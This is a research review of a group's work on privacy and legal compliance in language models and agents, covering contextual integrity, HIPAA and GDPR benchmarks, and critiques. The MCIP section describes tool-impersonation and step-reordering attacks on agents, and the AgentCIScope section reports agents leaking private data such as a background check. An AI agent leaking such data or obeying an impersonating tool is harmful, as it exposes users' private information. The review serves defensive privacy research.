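The group reviewed more than 200 papers on attacks and defences in *Privacy in Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which it updated in 2024. The best-developed defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the output reveals little about any one record. Formally, take two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record. A procedure M is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs O:

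Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

A small ε means the output would be almost as likely without the record, and δ allows a small chance of failure. The guarantee holds even against a very powerful attacker, but the noise usually makes the model worse, especially at complicated tasks.

The other defences have different weaknesses. Cryptography lets a model process data it can't read, but it is slow. Federated learning still requires organisations to share model updates, and attackers can sometimes reconstruct the training text from them. Unlearning tries to remove particular information from a trained model.

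Li and colleagues concluded that existing defences were not yet adequate. They also criticised the attacks, including the kind they had developed themselves. Many attacks assume more access than a real attacker would have, and the researchers thought attacks on embeddings made sense only in limited settings such as federated learning and embedding databases.

Agents have since made personal data harder to protect. With a simple chatbot, a developer could check for leaks in one place, the final answer. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) points out that an agent can also leak data through its database queries, the tools it calls, its messages to other agents and what it writes to memory. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control, which labels data and restricts where it can go. It was the only mechanism they reviewed that covered both leaks from combining harmless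 facts and leaks that build up over several sessions.

Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that tests an agent across all these channels under a single privacy policy. Some audits cover one channel. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), for example, gives commercial agents invented personal details, including card numbers and health information, then questions them to see what remains in their memory.

Li and colleagues raised a problem in their survey that even a perfect filter for names, numbers and addresses wouldn't solve. A chatbot that removes every place name can't help someone find a nearby restaurant, and a long conversation can reveal who a person is without containing anything on the filter's list. The researchers called for systems that judge privacy from context, which became the group's next line of research.

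## Privacy norms and law as a standard for AI safety

A program that judges privacy from context needs a standard for what is acceptable. Song's group took its standard from contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of its context, such as health care or education. The group then turned to privacy law as a written source of such norms, and in 2025 it proposed using law as the standard for AI safety in general.

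### Contextual integrity

The theory describes any flow of information by five parameters:

- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, the person the information is about
- the type of information
- the condition of transfer, which Nissenbaum calls the "transmission principle", such as consent or confidentiality

Changing one or two of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. Suppose a hospital holds the result of a patient's blood test:

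| Sender | Recipient | Subject | Information | Condition | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Specialist | Patient | Test result | In confidence, for treatment | Yes |
| Hospital | Employer | Patient | Test result | Without the patient's knowledge | No |
| Hospital | Employer | Patient | Test result | At the patient's request | Usually |

A filter that checks only for medical data can't distinguish these flows. It either blocks the result from reaching the specialist, who needs it, or lets the employer see it.

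### Turning privacy law into cases

Most privacy norms are unwritten, but statutes spell some of them out. In *GoldCoin*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) used the Privacy Rule of HIPAA, the main US law on health information. Few court cases are freely available to train a model on, so they had GPT-4 write some.

The program arranged the rule as a tree and treated each path from the top down to a detailed clause as one norm. GPT-4 sorted the norms and found 269 that permit a flow of information and 40 that forbid one. For each norm, it then wrote short stories that specify the parties, their roles, the information and the conditions. Filters removed stories that lacked a key parameter or didn't match their norm, and the program kept one story per norm.

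Fan and colleagues trained four small open models on the stories and tested them on 107 real US court cases. The models had to identify the parameters, find the relevant clause and then give a verdict. They were right in 69-79% of cases, but a model that always answered "permitted" would have done slightly better, because about four in five of the cases were permitted, according to the count in the group's later benchmark *PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

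Macro-F1 is a fairer measure because it gives permitted and forbidden cases equal weight. A model that always answered "permitted" would score about 45 out of 100. Training raised one model, Mistral 7B, from 49 to 67. It reached only 61 without the step of identifying the parameters, so the theory itself seems to help. Training on the text of the law alone lowered the scores of three of the four models.

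The group developed the idea in three further projects. *Privacy Checklist* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024) links a searchable tree of HIPAA's rules to graphs of roles and types of information. This lets a program identify a surgeon, for example, as a "covered entity", the law's term for those it binds. PrivaCI-Bench extends the tests to two European Union laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act, and has 6,351 cases. *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to train a small model to judge such cases.

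### Agents that use tools

*MCIP* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the five parameters to agents. Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic. MCIP adds a log, which records each step as a flow of information, and a guardrail model, which checks the log for signs of danger.

For example, a user gives an assistant their weight and height and asks for their body mass index. The assistant sends the numbers to a calculator and passes the result back to the user. An attacker could offer a tool that has the same name as the calculator but collects the numbers and returns nothing, in which case only the recipient in the log is wrong. Other attacks add or remove a step, such as a security check, or change the order so that the agent reads data before checking that it has permission.

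Jing and colleagues trained the guardrail on 13,830 synthetic logs, because they had no real ones. Its task was to classify each interaction as safe or as involving one of ten risks. Training raised its accuracy from 13% to 54%, compared with 42% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. But on tools absent from the training data, it scored 42% and DeepSeek-R1 49%, so some of the gain was specific to the training material. Training also cut the model's score on a general test of tool use from 72% to 66%.

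Recent agents still often break privacy norms. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), a team outside HKUST, built a test called AgentCIScope, partly from PrivaCI-Bench cases. They gave 12 agents 936 tasks involving email, calendars and documents. The instructions never asked for private information, but their wording encouraged agents to share too much. The share of tasks in which an agent leaked private information ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework. In one task, an agent running GPT-6 Astra included a candidate's background check in an update to a hiring manager.

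These rates come from a stress test, so they probably overstate leaks in ordinary use. The differences between types of data are more informative. On average, the agents leaked credit card details in 17% of cases but personal preferences in 85%. They protect information that looks sensitive in any context much better than information that is private only in some contexts, which is the weakness Song's group had described.

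### The case for law as a safety standard

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Compliance*, moved from privacy to safety as a whole. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Safeguards need a list of what counts as unsafe, whether developers train it into a model or put it in a separate guardrail.
2. Existing lists are ad hoc, and they miss much of what language models do, especially as agents.
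3. Law is systematic and rigorous, and the EU already has the AI Act for AI systems and the GDPR for data.
4. Developers should therefore use these laws as their safety standard.

Hu and colleagues call this approach "the future for solving LLM [large language model] safety". The complaint about ad hoc lists is reasonable, but it also applies to MCIP, whose list of risks the group drew up itself. The conclusion also holds only if an AI system that obeys these laws is safe.

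Hu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 write cases based on the laws to test how well models apply them. For each path through a law's tree of clauses, it wrote one permitted case and one prohibited case, with parties, facts and arguments for each side. This produced 1,684 cases for the AI Act and 1,012 for the GDPR, split evenly between training and testing.

They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in two stages. It first learned to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

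R = F × (C + 1/9)

F is 1 if the answer has the required format and 0 if not. C is 1 if the verdict matches the case's label and 0 if not. The reward therefore has three possible values:

- 0 for the wrong format, even if the verdict is right
- 1/9 for the right format with the wrong verdict
- 10/9 for the right format with the right verdict

The model writes five answers to each case, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Hu and colleagues say a sound verdict must cite the relevant law and apply it correctly, but the reward depends on neither. An answer that relies on the wrong article still receives a reward of 10/9 if its verdict is right.

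| Accuracy on the test cases | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, a guardrail model | 48.3% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 56.4% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-8B after imitation | 63.7% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning | 66.9% | 77.3% |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. Even after both stages, the model was wrong on a third of the AI Act cases.

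### Are the cases reliable?

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored only 59% on AI Act cases it had written. It wrote each case from a particular clause and probably had less guidance when judging it, which would explain part of the low score. But many cases may lack the facts that would make them lawful or unlawful, in which case their labels mean little. Three doctoral students rated a sample of 50 cases from each law and gave high marks for fit with the law, coherence and relevance, but they did not check whether the verdicts were correct.

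If the labels are unreliable, Qwen3-8B may have partly learned how DeepSeek writes permitted and prohibited cases. The random split makes this easier, because two cases based on the same clause can end up with one in the training set and the other in the test set.

The group's next dataset, *OmniCompliance-100K* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), was meant to replace invented cases with real ones. It contains 106,009 cases under 12,985 rules from 74 laws and policies, including Chinese data laws, EU financial rules and the policies of companies such as OpenAI and Reddit. An agent running Grok 4.1 searched official and authoritative websites for cases under each rule, summarised them and discarded poor matches.

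Models did far better on these cases. The best model, GLM-4.5, averaged a macro-F1 of about 94 on major laws. Llama Guard 3, which was designed to catch harmful content rather than breaches of data law, scored 28 across the dataset. The AI Act's chapter on prohibited practices was harder, and none of the four models Hu and colleagues examined chapter by chapter reached 80 on it.

Qwen2.5-3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, scored 89 and beat Grok 4.1, which suggests that some of the summaries give the answer away. Almost every law in the dataset has about nine cases per rule, including both HIPAA, passed in 1996, and California's SB 53, an AI safety law signed in September 2025. Real enforcement would be much less even. The group's "cases" include examples of violations and reports of how companies fixed them, so many are probably not rulings.

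*ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), on which Song is the last author, deals with cases where facts are missing. For example, most models would treat a person's agreement to ChatGPT's terms of use as valid consent, but if the person is a child under 13 in the EU, the GDPR requires a guardian's consent. ContextLens therefore asks a language model about separate parts of a law and lets it answer "not sure". Fixed rules then combine the answers, with exceptions for special situations overriding general principles.

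Three models using this method found missing facts in at least 98% of the PrivaCI-Bench cases they judged, usually five to seven per case. A case counts if the model answers "not sure" even once, and the GDPR version allows that answer on 32 points, so the figure exaggerates the problem. Still, one example shows that the problem is real. PrivaCI-Bench labels an update to Microsoft's privacy policy as permitted, but Gemini 2.5 Flash found no lawful basis for it in the description, and Li and colleagues concede that the model may be right. PrivaCI-Bench took many of its permitted GDPR cases from companies' privacy policies, on the assumption that companies write them to comply with the law.

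ContextLens raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the AI Act cases from 71% to 88%. This result is partly circular, because the method uses an online questionnaire about the Act, and PrivaCI-Bench generated its AI Act cases from the same questionnaire. ContextLens lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 92% to 83% on the GDPR cases, which have no such link.

### Objections to law as a standard

Even a model that applied the law perfectly could do harm. The AI Act, for example, doesn't cover systems used only for military or national security purposes. A system can also break the law without endangering anyone, for instance if its developer files the wrong paperwork.

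Safety Compliance contains some evidence of this mismatch. Hu and colleagues had their trained model assign existing safety test data, such as requests for harmful content, to chapters of the two laws. It found no matching chapter for 16-20% of the data. Under the AI Act, it assigned most of the rest to the chapters on prohibited practices and penalties. The researchers considered this a good fit, but rules on penalties set punishments for violations and do not define which behaviour is dangerous.

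Laws also differ between places. HIPAA applies to health care providers, insurers and clearinghouses, so a blood test result that it protects in a hospital may lose that protection in a fitness app. The GDPR would cover both. An agent that works across borders needs a way to choose between such rules, but ContextLens does not address conflicts between laws. When a law changes, developers must retrain a model like the one in Safety Compliance. A searchable store of rules, as in Privacy Checklist, is easier to update, although experts still have to check how a program has divided up a new law.

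Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) criticise the group's use of Nissenbaum's theory in *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*. They break the theory into four tenets:

- Privacy is the appropriate flow of information, not secrecy.
- Appropriate flows conform to privacy norms.
- Five parameters define a flow.
- When a flow breaks a norm, an ethical analysis decides whether it is legitimate anyway.

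They reviewed nine projects and found that GoldCoin and Privacy Checklist followed only the tenet about parameters. They mainly object that legal statutes are not privacy norms. Photographing a stranger on a train, for example, may be legal but can still violate that person's privacy. GoldCoin and Privacy Checklist treat a breach of HIPAA as a breach of privacy, so they would miss privacy violations that the law allows.

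Both projects also leave out the ethical analysis of who gains and loses from a new flow of information, how the flow affects values such as fairness and democracy, and whether it serves the purpose of its context. For instance, doctors in the United States must report certain diseases to the authorities. Patients may object, but the practice serves public health. A new AI service could break an old norm for similarly good reasons, or it could follow every law and still make health care worse.

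Shvartzshnaider and Duddu add that models may change their answers when a question is reworded or its options are reordered. None of the nine projects tested for both effects. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu still accept that researchers can use the five parameters to check legal compliance, as long as they don't present the result as privacy in Nissenbaum's sense.

PrivaCI-Bench and ContextLens both cite Shvartzshnaider and Duddu as related work and continue to use law as their standard. The group now describes its goal as "compliance", which avoids part of the objection because one can test compliance without claiming to measure privacy. But the term doesn't help with the larger claim in Safety Compliance, which requires compliance to stand for safety.

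A weaker version of that claim, that law should be the minimum standard, is easier to defend. Legislatures debate laws in public, courts settle disputes about their meaning, and developers have to obey them anyway. A company's own list of unsafe content has none of these advantages, but it can cover harms that legislators have not yet considered.

### Song's stated views on AI

On his web page, Song describes the agents he aims to build as "(super) human-level" and says that practical applications also require attention to privacy, security and fairness. One of his current topics is the software around a model, such as its memory and skills. He includes compliance with laws, company rules and social norms in this topic.

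Compliance has also become a regular subject of his talks. In summer 2025 he spoke at Huawei about agents that comply with rules; several Huawei researchers co-wrote MCIP. In 2026 he gave a talk called "Trustworthy AI through the Lens of Compliance" at a KDD workshop and presented a new version in October.

Song's broadest remark on values, under "human value alignment that may be beyond trustworthiness", is a list of the five Confucian virtues: benevolence (*ren*), righteousness (*yi*), propriety (*li*), wisdom (*zhi*) and trustworthiness (*xin*). Trustworthiness, the usual label for research on privacy and safety, is only one of the five. He doesn't explain on the page how a developer would train or test for the other four.

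The page contains no statement about catastrophic risks from AI, a pause in its development or new regulation. Song's work on applying existing laws doesn't imply a position on any of them.
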